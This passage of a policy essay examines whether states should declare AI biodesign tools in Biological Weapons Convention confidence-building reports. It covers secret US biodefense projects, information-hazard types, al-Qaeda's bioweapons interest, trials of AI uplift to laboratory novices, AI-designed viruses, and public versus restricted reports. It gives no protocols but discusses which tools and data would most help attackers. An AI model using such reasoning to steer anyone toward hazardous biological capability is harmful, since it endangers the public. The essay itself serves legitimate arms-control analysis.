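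Mahley also argued that visitors could infer commercial secrets. A visitor who learned a plant's total capacity could estimate the size of its market and its likely profits, and the ordinary equipment layout could show how the company produced more cheaply than its rivals. The draft had rules to protect confidential information, but Mahley thought a company would have to use them constantly and still couldn't be sure what inspectors had worked out. Using them often might also make the company look as if it had something to hide.

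Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information, because the relevant American facilities alone numbered in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and kept changing. His objection went further than Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which enough openness always reveals cheating. If he was right, the United States would have accepted the risks of openness without gaining any reassurance. Most countries in the negotiations disagreed. They expected declarations and visits to make cheating riskier, even if inspectors couldn't catch every cheat.

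### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The American argument about sensitive biodefense work looked different six weeks later. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed in The New York Times that the United States had been running secret projects that imitated the steps a state or terrorist group would take to make biological weapons. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat.

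**Clear Vision** was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale on the international market. It tried to obtain one and failed, so it had a model built, and the contractor Battelle tested how well the model would spread its contents. According to intelligence officials, the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

**Bacchus** was a Defense Department project that tested whether someone could build a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Its staff assembled one in the Nevada desert and, like the Clear Vision team, used only harmless substitutes for weapons agents. The newspaper described the factory but did not name the project. The name appears in Tucker's account.

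In early 2001, under a program called Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency drew up plans to reproduce a modified strain of the anthrax bacterium that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The agency wanted to know whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would work against the strain. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. When news of the plans appeared, nobody in the United States had yet made the strain.

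Secrecy also kept some of this from the country's leaders. Miller and colleagues reported that the Pentagon never told the White House about the factory and that nobody briefed President Clinton on the programs, despite his strong interest in germ weapons.

Tucker writes that the United States had left all three projects out of its CBM reports, although it had long presented those reports as the standard for others to follow. The Bush administration's explanation seemed to imply that the reports covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA or other agencies. That would excuse omitting Clear Vision at most, because the agencies behind Bacchus and Jefferson both belonged to the Defense Department.

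Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Many had argued that the draft would give adversaries "a road map" to the country's most serious vulnerabilities. It would probably have allowed inspections of the Ohio laboratory where Battelle, the contractor, was to make the modified anthrax.

In International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke denied that secrecy about these projects had influenced the decision. But in the same answer she listed the exposure of biodefense capabilities among the protocol's faults, so her denial covered only these projects and not the general concern.

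### The legal argument

The White House acknowledged the research on the day of the story and called it purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. The government argued that this purpose made the work legal, and Clarke said that the treaty allowed small amounts of an agent for defensive work. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had concluded that Clear Vision was legal for the same reason.

Critics replied that purpose matters only for Article I's ban on agents and toxins, and that the article's ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no exception for defense. On this reading, the United States could study a pathogen to test a vaccine but could not build a copy of a Soviet bomb to see how it worked. According to Tucker, the critics reasoned that if defensive intent excused munitions as well as agents, a state could assemble every part of a biological weapon and call it defensive research.

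Some American officials had made the same objection in private. After the Clear Vision tests ended in 2000, a State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb. The CIA disagreed, and the government never settled the question.

The government's best answer was that the model could not have worked as a weapon. But Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when states negotiated the BWC, thought the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". He objected to the secrecy, telling Miller and colleagues that once a secret program comes out, other countries ignore the lawyers' distinctions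 and choose the harshest interpretation.

### Declaring a project or waiting for its discovery

A government deciding whether to declare a sensitive project has to compare the harm from declaring it with the harm from somebody else exposing it later. Suppose declaring that the project exists would do 2 units of harm and later exposure would do 10. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year, it reaches about 40 percent over ten years. The expected harm from staying silent is then 4 units, twice the harm from declaring. For a one-year project, the expected harm from staying silent is only 0.5 units. If the declaration had to include test results, and the harm from declaring rose to 8 units, staying silent would do less expected harm in both cases.

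The 2001 case suggests that revealing a project's existence and general purpose need not do much harm. When a reporter repeatedly asked Clarke whether the disclosures threatened the United States, she eventually said she didn't think the detail revealed had harmed the program. Her remark is good evidence because she had just been defending the secrecy. She also said Project Jefferson's existence had not been classified, only details of its work. If so, the United States could have named the program in its CBM reports without revealing a secret.

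Being found out also harmed the United States less than one might expect. Brugger found little international reaction, and European governments stayed silent in public. But one European official said that the revelations would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefense, and harder for the United States to win support for its alternatives to the protocol. Terrorists attacked New York and Washington a week after the story appeared, and letters containing anthrax followed. The official expected the September attacks to soften criticism of the American proposals.

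Other governments can't count on such a mild response. Tucker thinks that if Iran had run the same projects in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the BWC. Arvenia is in a similar position because Belmark already suspects it. If a journalist discovered an undeclared Arvenian model for predicting how pathogens might evade vaccines, Belmark's analysts would not assume it was defensive, and any explanation Arvenia gave afterwards would sound like an excuse.

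Some critics objected to the American research itself, even if the government was open about it. *Biological Threat Assessment* describes a "biological security dilemma", in which one country's study of possible weapons makes others feel less safe and start similar studies. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. A declaration could show that such a project was less sinister than a rival had imagined, but it would confirm that the project existed.

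Tucker proposed that the United States list all of its biodefense work in its CBM reports, including classified projects, but omit technical details that could help an attacker. Where it withheld something, it would explain why it had done the work and why it couldn't say more. Under this approach, the Arvenian institute would declare every program at about level 2 and go beyond that level only where the data was already public.

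Even a short description can reveal a gap, though. The full purpose of the anthrax work under Project Jefferson was to learn whether the existing vaccine would protect soldiers against a particular modified strain. A government that declares this purpose admits that it doesn't know the answer. The United States could have truthfully written that it was testing existing vaccines against possible new threats, which would have revealed much less to an attacker. Arvenia could describe its model in similarly general terms, as one that predicts weaknesses in its vaccines, without saying which vaccines it had tested or which had failed.

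## Could a declaration help someone build a weapon?

Belmark would already need a weapon to exploit a gap in Arvenia's defenses. Someone still trying to make one might read the same entry to learn which AI models and datasets are worth pursuing. The specimen contains no model weights, biological sequences or laboratory protocols, so nobody could build a weapon directly from it. But less specific information can also help, and how much depends on what the reader already knows and can do.

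### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classifies these risks partly by the form the information takes. Four of his types apply to an AI entry.

| Type of hazard | What does the harm | Where it could arise in the specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen | Nowhere, though level 4 reveals that unpublished measurements exist |
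| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | Level 5, where a score shows that a method works |
| Attention hazard | Attention drawn to something potent, even if it is already public | Level 3, if Arvenia named its models, and level 4 |
| Template hazard | An example that others can copy | Levels 2 to 4 together, which outline how to set up such a program |

Naming a tool is mainly an attention hazard, because it directs people to particular models among those already public. Suppose 1,000 biodesign models are public, ten of them would help with some harmful project, and a skilled group has time to try 20. If the group picks at random, it has about an 18 percent chance of trying at least one of the ten. If an official list narrowed the 1,000 to 50, including all ten, the chance would be over 99 percent. A real group would not pick at random, so it would gain less from the list.

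The gain comes from how the officials chose the 50 models. If they had listed models that vaccine institutes use, and dangerous models were no more common among those than elsewhere, the group's chance would still be about 18 percent. A list of tools in use is therefore much safer than a list of tools that worry experts, like the one RAND withheld.

When Arvenia mentions its 30,000 unpublished measurements, readers learn that the data exists and which institute has it. Most can't use this information, but a foreign intelligence service could try to steal the data. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for a resource that a malicious group lacks. Laboratory measurements do this, since whoever steals them doesn't have to run the experiments. A thief would gain little from Arvenia's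 measurements because they concern antibodies, which protect people, but would gain more from measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous.

A successful test result is an idea hazard. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. Arvenia's 81 percent score for influenza antibodies would mostly encourage other people to design antibodies. An equally good score for predicting a dangerous trait would encourage people who want to produce that trait. Removing the model's name would reduce the attention hazard but not the idea hazard, because the reader would still know that the approach works.

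Template hazards arise from the entry as a whole. Bostrom says a competitor might imitate processes and organizational structures. A government that wanted its own program could copy Arvenia's mix of 38 staff, an adapted public model and a purpose-built dataset. This would be of little help to a small group, which couldn't afford the 14 million euros.

Lewis and colleagues also suggest treating each fact as a piece of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. By this test, the name of a popular model is a minor piece. The hardest to find may be practical skill that no form covers.

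However, the risk from a declaration can change over time. Lewis and colleagues advise considering future hazards as well as present ones, because a technique may soon become much cheaper. CBM reports stay in the ISU's archive for decades, so an official who approves an entry in 2027 is also approving it for readers in 2040, who may have far better tools for acting on it.

### Al-Qaeda and the Western warnings

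In the best-known example of an attention hazard in biology, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological program, according to Lewis and colleagues, who cite a 2002 New Yorker article.

The most direct evidence is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, who headed al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". He attributed this to constant Western warnings about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

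Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the message by accident. His laptop was smashed while he was covering the war in Afghanistan, and he bought two used computers for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarizes his account in The Atlantic. The seller said they came from Atif's office. Thieves had apparently taken them the night before Kabul fell in November 2001.

The message is good evidence in some ways. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague about practical matters, so he had little reason to make a propaganda point. The timing also fits, because he and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons program the following month.

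But this is a single message, and it doesn't identify the warnings. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that one may have been US defense secretary William Cohen's television appearance in November 1997, when he held up a bag of sugar to show how little of a biological agent could kill half of Washington. A photograph of this was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

Another possible explanation is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after that attack. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden declared that acquiring them was a religious duty. Western warnings therefore can't have created the group's general interest in mass killing. They may well have turned its leaders' attention to biology, but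 nobody can show that the program would not have existed without them, so it is too strong to say that they prompted it.

The warnings gave al-Qaeda a goal but not the ability to reach it. The program began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the first scientist failed to obtain the bacterial strain he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, thought the group got further. According to the Deccan Herald, he believed it had a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001, but apparently had not made a weapon when the American-led invasion forced its scientists to flee.

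Al-Zawahiri noticed officials repeatedly telling the public that such weapons were dangerous and easy to make. A government would be saying neither if it declared, in a routine AI entry, that an institute uses a protein model to design vaccines. A form headed "models of biosecurity concern" would come much closer to those warnings, because each government that filled it in would be certifying that its tools were dangerous. Ministers could do the same damage in a press release, even if the form itself were harmlessly worded.

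Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If Arvenia named three of its models and blacked out the fourth, readers would be most curious about the fourth.

### From reading an entry to causing harm

A reader who wants to use an entry to build a weapon has to notice something useful in it, gain access to the model or data, use them competently, and make and test the result. What the entry contributes would depend on the step and the reader.

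| Step | Novice | Skilled group | State program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice something useful | The name of a tool he or she may not have heard of | A shorter list of tools to consider | Little, because its specialists follow the field |
| Gain access | Nothing | An idea of whom to approach for unpublished data | A target for its spies |
| Use it competently | Nothing | A hint about which methods work | Test results that may save some experiments |
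| Make and test the result | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing |

Even if a declaration helps a group notice a suitable tool, the later steps limit the group's chance of success. Suppose a skilled group has a 20 percent chance of noticing the tool, a 50 percent chance of getting access to it, a 40 percent chance of using it well and a 5 percent chance of making and testing something that works. If the entry doubles the chance of noticing the tool, the overall chance of success rises from 0.2 percent to 0.4 percent.

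A novice might have chances of 5, 50, 10 and 0.1 percent at the same steps. The overall chance would then be 2.5 in a million, or 5 in a million if the entry doubles the first chance to 10 percent. For a state program whose staff would have found the tool 95 percent of the time anyway, the entry can raise the overall chance by only about a twentieth. All these figures are made up, and the real ones are unknown.

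The number of attackers matters too. A thousand such novices would together have about a 0.25 percent chance of producing one success, slightly more than the single skilled group. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that publicizing easily discovered facts does little harm if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know them already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never make even an easy discovery alone.

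Well-funded groups have failed to make working biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and equipment, but it had acquired only a harmless vaccine strain of the bacterium it tried to spread in Tokyo in 1993. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes a February 2024 meeting where experts from 32 countries tried out a scientific advisory body for the BWC. The experts noted that turning an AI design into a biological agent takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. At the time, they knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI.

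An entry that also declared laboratory methods or automated equipment might indirectly help a state with the last step, but the specimen has no field for either. If AI itself is making the later steps easier, though, naming a useful tool will be more help to someone who couldn't have used it before.

### What the laboratory trial found

On written tests, AI already gives novices considerable help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed those without them on computer-based biology tasks, although on many tests the models did better alone. On one virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, while leading experts without it averaged 22 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent alone.

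Laboratory work is harder to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by Active Site, an American non-profit. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that modeled the production of a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no technical instruction. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

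Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). But more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty was wide, ranging from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

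The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were novices using the models of mid-2025, and more experienced users or other models might do better. But the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would first have to set up.

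One of the trial's senior authors later discussed it in a post for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. He recalled that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result left open how much such a model could help a novice in the laboratory. One common explanation for the gap between test performance and practical help was tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through laboratory work and find hard to put into words.

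A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the chatbots, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), suggests another explanation. It examines one step that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right materials and method for one task. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

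But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded at the laboratory work, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Still, the chatbots' mistakes clearly held some people back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

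The trial offers little direct evidence about declarations. Its participants had the names of the best chatbots from the start, and a list of biodesign models would not have given them correct advice or laboratory skill. The later analysis is more worrying because it suggests that bad advice was part of the barrier, and AI developers are quickly improving the advice chatbots give. A novice with a better chatbot could make more use of a tool's name, but the chatbot could probably supply the name too, in which case listing the tool in a declaration would add nothing.

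### Well-resourced groups and AI-designed viruses

Developers' assessments suggest that skilled groups are the more immediate concern. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A company may have reasons to overstate or understate the risks of its own product. Still, this assessment is consistent with the path described above, in which skilled people have the best chance of using what they read, though they also have the least need for a government declaration to find it.

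The AI-designed viruses that the Working Group's chair mentioned in August 2026 show how quickly a technical limit can disappear. At the InterAcademy Partnership meeting in early 2024, the experts said one limitation of protein design tools was that they didn't scale to more complex systems such as viruses. In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genome models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked.

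These viruses can't infect people, and the specialists who designed them knew the natural version well. More than nine in ten of the designs failed, so laboratory work was still essential. But the experiment shows that "genome model" in a declaration can now mean a tool that produces working viruses. Arvenia would add little to the danger by declaring that it has a genome model, since the idea is already well known, but it would add more by declaring that its model had succeeded with a kind of virus nobody had designed before.

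### Grading biological data by risk

Because models learn their abilities from data, some researchers want to control the most hazardous data instead of the tools. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would sort biological datasets into levels by the harm that models trained on them might enable, similar to the containment levels used for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data linking pathogens' genetics to their most dangerous traits.

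Such grades would let a state declare how hazardous its training data is without describing what the data is about, whereas level 4 of the specimen combines the two. Arvenia, for example, could report only that all its training data belongs to the lowest grade. If Belmark accepted the grading, it would learn that the models probably lack the most worrying abilities, but it would still have no way to check.

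An honest declaration that an institute holds top-grade data would show a thief exactly where to look, even if it contained no technical details. Declaring grades would therefore be safest for states with nothing hazardous to report, and readers would soon suspect that a blank entry meant hazardous data. Experts would also have to agree on the grades, and a dataset's grade might rise as models become able to extract more from it.

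### Defenders need to know too

Scientists who develop defenses, regulators and companies that sell synthetic DNA all have reasons to want to know which tools matter. DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences and must update their screening to keep up with what new tools can produce. They are also under growing pressure to screen well. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a biosecurity news digest from Homeland Security News Wire, includes a *Science* report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. The startup in the title, Radical Numerics, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, which requires some knowledge of what AI-engineered pathogens look like.

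Secrecy has hindered defenders before. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said existing antitoxins couldn't neutralize it. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also made it harder for other laboratories to study the toxin and develop a treatment. When those laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

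Leaving a tool out of a declaration also does little to prevent misuse when anyone can download it. Public catalogues already list over a thousand models, and most of the tools that RAND's index rated as high concern are open source. A malicious reader is unlikely to learn about these tools first from a CBM report. Bostrom's warning about drawing attention still applies to open tools, but mainly when someone singles out the dangerous ones.

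Defenders, however, would learn less from a declaration than this argument suggests. A DNA supplier needs to know what a tool can produce. If the tool is open, the supplier can find out by running it, whether or not Arvenia has declared it. If the tool is unpublished, neither the supplier nor an attacker can run it, unless someone steals it or builds another. For most tools, then, leaving the name out of a CBM report would make little difference to defenders or attackers.

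The exception is a specific discovery that defenders need to act on. Suppose the Arvenian institute found that one of its models could produce designs that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. The suppliers would need to know quickly and in detail. A general mention in next April's report would be too late and too vague to help them, and an attacker might learn from it that a weakness existed. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online essay on information hazards in biology, note that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. The institute should tell the suppliers directly and leave the finding out of its CBM report at least until they have fixed the problem.

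## Should the declaration be public or restricted to states parties?

If Arvenia restricts its CBM report, Belmark can still read it, because both countries have joined the BWC. The password on restricted reports keeps out only the public and the few states that haven't joined. Restriction can therefore help a government that worries about terrorists, commercial competitors or newspapers, but it offers almost no protection against a rival state. To keep sensitive information from a rival, a government has to leave it out of the report.

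### How many reports are public?

*BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, the Johns Hopkins interview study, counts 104 reports for 2023, of which 31 were public. (CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives a total of 106 for that year, probably because some reports arrived late.) According to the United Nations transcript of Feakes's August 2025 briefing, 35 percent of the reports received so far that year were public and the rest were restricted. With 102 reports received, that is about 36 public ones. Feakes said that about 60 percent of reports are usually restricted, so the figures show no clear trend. Anyone can count the public reports for 2026 on UNODA's portal.

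Thirty-six reports cover about a fifth of the 189 states parties. For the rest, the public can see at most that a report exists.

Restriction also shuts out some governments in practice. About 440 people from 126 states parties were registered on the ISU's platform in August 2025. The other 63 states parties had nobody registered to open a restricted report there. Until they register someone, their officials can read only public reports on the platform.

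The platform had also recorded more than 13,000 visitors and 34,000 page views. Many of the visitors must have come from outside the registered group, unless the platform counts return visits as new visitors. They viewed fewer than three pages each on average, so most were probably not studying the reports closely.

### Who gains access when a report is public?

| Reader | Can it open a restricted report? | What it would gain from a public one |
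|---|---|---|
| Rival government in the BWC | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Allied government in the BWC | Yes | Almost nothing, and Arvenia can brief it privately |
| Government outside the BWC | No | The whole report, without having to ask another government |
| Independent researcher | No | Data to compare across years and countries |
| Journalist | No | A document to check against official statements, or to quote out of context |
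| Company | No | Information about competitors that work for the state |
| Terrorist group | No | Whatever help the entry contains |

The effect of restricting reports to states parties depends on the region. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are states parties, so they could all read a restricted report. In the Middle East, however, Israel has not signed the treaty, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). If Jordan restricted its report, Iran and Saudi Arabia could read it, but Israel and Egypt would have no official access, so the AI entry could not reassure them.

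Restricting declarations to states parties hinders terrorists most, because they have no password and no government to ask for access. The restriction would matter little for an entry that makes routine mention of a popular protein model, and much more for one that lists dangerous models or hazardous datasets.

Restricting reports to states parties would only partly protect companies. Suppose a vaccine company supplied some of the Arvenian institute's antibody measurements. A competitor could not learn this from a restricted report, but officials in the competitor's country could, and they might pass the information on. The company has the least protection when its main competitor is owned by a foreign state.

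### Leaks and intelligence use

Some uses of CBM reports against the states that submitted them are well documented. Governments told the Johns Hopkins researchers that they pick out reports from states they suspect, and Russia has publicly accused Ukraine of leaving projects out of its reports. Neither use required a leak. The password limits who can open a report, but it can't stop an authorized reader from describing the contents in a speech.

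The risk of leaks is harder to judge. Neither Feakes's briefing nor the Johns Hopkins study mentions a restricted report that became public without permission. This is only weak evidence that the reports don't leak, since few newspapers would care about a list of vaccine plants, and an intelligence service from outside the treaty would keep quiet about obtaining a copy. Intelligence services of states parties presumably combine the reports with their own sources, but this too is conjecture.

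The risk of a leak depends partly on how many people have access. Suppose each of 440 registered users had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking a report, whether deliberately or through a stolen password. The chance of at least one leak would be about 36 percent a year. At 1 in 10,000 per user, it would be about 4 percent a year and 36 percent over ten years. These odds are invented, and the calculation assumes that users act independently. Even so, it suggests that Arvenia should not put anything in a restricted report that would do serious damage if made public.

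### What outsiders can do with a public report

The reports can build confidence only if somebody analyzes them, and at present few people do. The ISU has neither the staff nor the mandate to study their contents, so it publishes statistics on how many arrive. Switzerland told the Working Group in August 2025 that it would like the ISU's report to have a "qualitative dimension" as well. If the reports were public, universities and non-governmental organizations could do some of this analysis.

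A researcher could compare ten years of Arvenia's entries with one another and with other sources. In slides for the Working Group, UNIDIR (2023) lists publications, patents and trade data among the open sources that can add to what states report. Epoch AI's catalogue of models would be an obvious source to add for an AI entry.

Outsiders already do some analysis of this kind. The Johns Hopkins study cites work by the Research Group for Biological Arms Control, and itself uses the ISU's participation records to examine whether a first report leads to more. Of 128 states parties that had submitted their first report by 2020, 88 reported in at least half of the following years. Delegates often describe the first report as the hardest. This pattern fits their view, but the states that kept reporting may have been keener from the start.

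That calculation needed only the names of the countries and the dates, but an analyst needs the contents to find a contradiction. The *Pandora Report*, for example, pointed out that the laboratory at Sergiev Posad-6 was missing from Russia's Form A.

Such discoveries are more likely when more people read the declaration. Suppose Arvenia leaves a model out of its report, and each careful reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing. If three governments read the report carefully, the chance that at least one notices is 14 percent. If 20 outside researchers do so too, the chance rises to 69 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers tend to consult the same papers and miss the same things. But even a moderate increase would make it riskier for a state to file a false entry.

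Public reports are also easier to process. When the ISU relaunched its platform in 2024, the automatic translation worked only on public reports because it relied on an outside company's software. A small foreign ministry could therefore struggle to read a restricted report in Chinese or Arabic, even though it is entitled to see it. Interviewees in the Johns Hopkins study expected the same difficulty with AI tools for comparing reports, since governments may be unwilling to submit restricted documents to an outside service.

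This case for publicity is weaker because governments choose whether to take part. A state with an open program and a free press is more likely to publish, so outside experts will spend much of their time on countries that raise no concern. They might find minor flaws in a cooperative state's entry but never see a secretive state's. Delegations nonetheless want more openness. Britain told the August 2025 meeting that it would welcome more public reports, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) notes calls from the floor for the same thing.

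### Are restricted reports more candid?

Supporters of restriction argue that officials write more freely for a small audience. But a restricted declaration would still go to 189 governments, so the argument can apply only to facts that Arvenia would tell all of them but not its own citizens. Those might include the name of a company that supplied data, the address of a building that has received threats, or a lapse in supervision that would embarrass a minister.

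Embarrassment is a particular concern for smaller states. Germany and Japan encourage newcomers to begin with a partial report and complete it over several years. Other governments understand this, but journalists may mistake the blank pages for concealment. Bhutan asked that any ISU analysis of the reports help states learn rather than rank their compliance, but nobody could impose that condition on outside researchers working from public reports.

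There is little evidence that restricted reports are more complete than public ones. The Johns Hopkins study did not compare the two, and several of its interviewees doubted that states had good reasons to restrict reports. They pointed out that governments routinely reveal similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, such as in external evaluations of their health systems and in reports on how they keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

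Many states may restrict their reports out of habit. Interviewees said some may not know that their reports are restricted, and others may have chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it. If so, outsiders can't infer that a restricted report contains anything sensitive, and the state that submitted it may be accepting the drawbacks of secrecy without needing it.

Public reports could be longer on average even if every government wrote more freely in private, because countries with large biodefense programs have more to report and some of them, including the United States and Britain, have made reports public. Comparing average lengths therefore would not show whether publication makes governments less forthcoming. A better test would check whether particular answers became shorter or vaguer when a state switched between public and restricted reporting. Outsiders can't read restricted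 reports, so a state party would have to run this test, or states parties would have to give the ISU a mandate to do so.

Until someone does this, I consider the claim that restriction makes states more candid plausible for commercial details and unproven for everything else. Restriction can't make Arvenia more candid about its defensive gaps, because the state it fears most has access to the restricted declarations.

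### Hostile publicity: the laboratories in Georgia

Governments also fear that a public entry will supply material for propaganda. A hostile newspaper writing about the specimen entry would ignore the vaccines and report that six of the staff are military and that the defense ministry provides 40 percent of the budget. Russia's accusations about American-supported laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine are the best test of this fear.

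The United States paid for the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia. In 2018 Russian officials accused the United States of using it for secret military biological work, which the American and Georgian governments denied. That November, foreign experts toured the center at Georgia's invitation, spoke to its staff and reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined an invitation to take part and continued to make the accusation.

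A short visit can't establish what happened in a building years earlier, and the host chose the guests. But the visitors saw far more than a CBM report contains. If the visit did not change Moscow's position, a public report would not have either. The visit instead helped other governments, which could now weigh the accusation against an account by people who had been inside.

### Hostile publicity: the laboratories in Ukraine

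In the Ukrainian case, Russia made the CBM reports part of its accusation. According to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Russia had run a low-level disinformation campaign about American-funded work in Ukraine for a decade and escalated it after invading in February 2022. It then relied on documents it said came from captured Ukrainian laboratories.

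In May 2022 the Russian Mission to the UN (2022) told the Security Council that neither the United States nor Ukraine had ever mentioned the activities in its CBM reports. That December the Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) said Ukraine had left out three projects, UP-4, Flu-Flyway and P-781, as well as funding from foreign military departments. It listed these omissions among the facts that, in its view, proved a violation of Article I.

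Even if Ukraine did leave the projects out of its reports, this would not prove a violation, because the treaty does not require the reports. The present forms may not have covered the information. Russia itself, in arguing for its new form, has called the lack of data on military biological work abroad a deficiency of the existing system.

The accused states answered in detail, but mostly in private. Russia used Article V to call a formal consultative meeting for September 2022, which UNODA counts as the second in the treaty's history, after one prompted by Cuba's complaint about the crop pest. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that 89 states parties heard from Russia, Ukraine and the United States over eight closed-door sessions. Afterwards the American spokesman Price said that his country and Ukraine had given thorough presentations and dispelled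 the allegations (*Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2022).

The final report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) records only that states reached no consensus on the outcome, though according to Think Global Health, only a small number of states, including China and Iran, supported further investigation of the laboratories. The American representative later claimed in *Right of Reply* (Ward, 2022) that Russia had never meant to engage. He said the Russian delegation had circulated a draft joint statement on the first day, before hearing the answers.

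Russia then complained to the Security Council in October and asked for a commission to investigate. UNODA told the Council that it had no evidence of Ukrainian work that violated the treaty. As The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* recounts, Moscow replied that UNODA was relying on Ukraine's own CBM reports and could not verify them. Russia was right about the lack of verification, which applies equally to its own reports, but this did not support its claim that Ukraine was making weapons.

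Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find the evidence convincing, and the proposal failed. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained. No international body has found that Ukraine or the United States broke the treaty in these laboratories. The accusation failed because Russia couldn't persuade other governments, and the Council sent no investigators to check it.

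### Would restriction have helped Ukraine?

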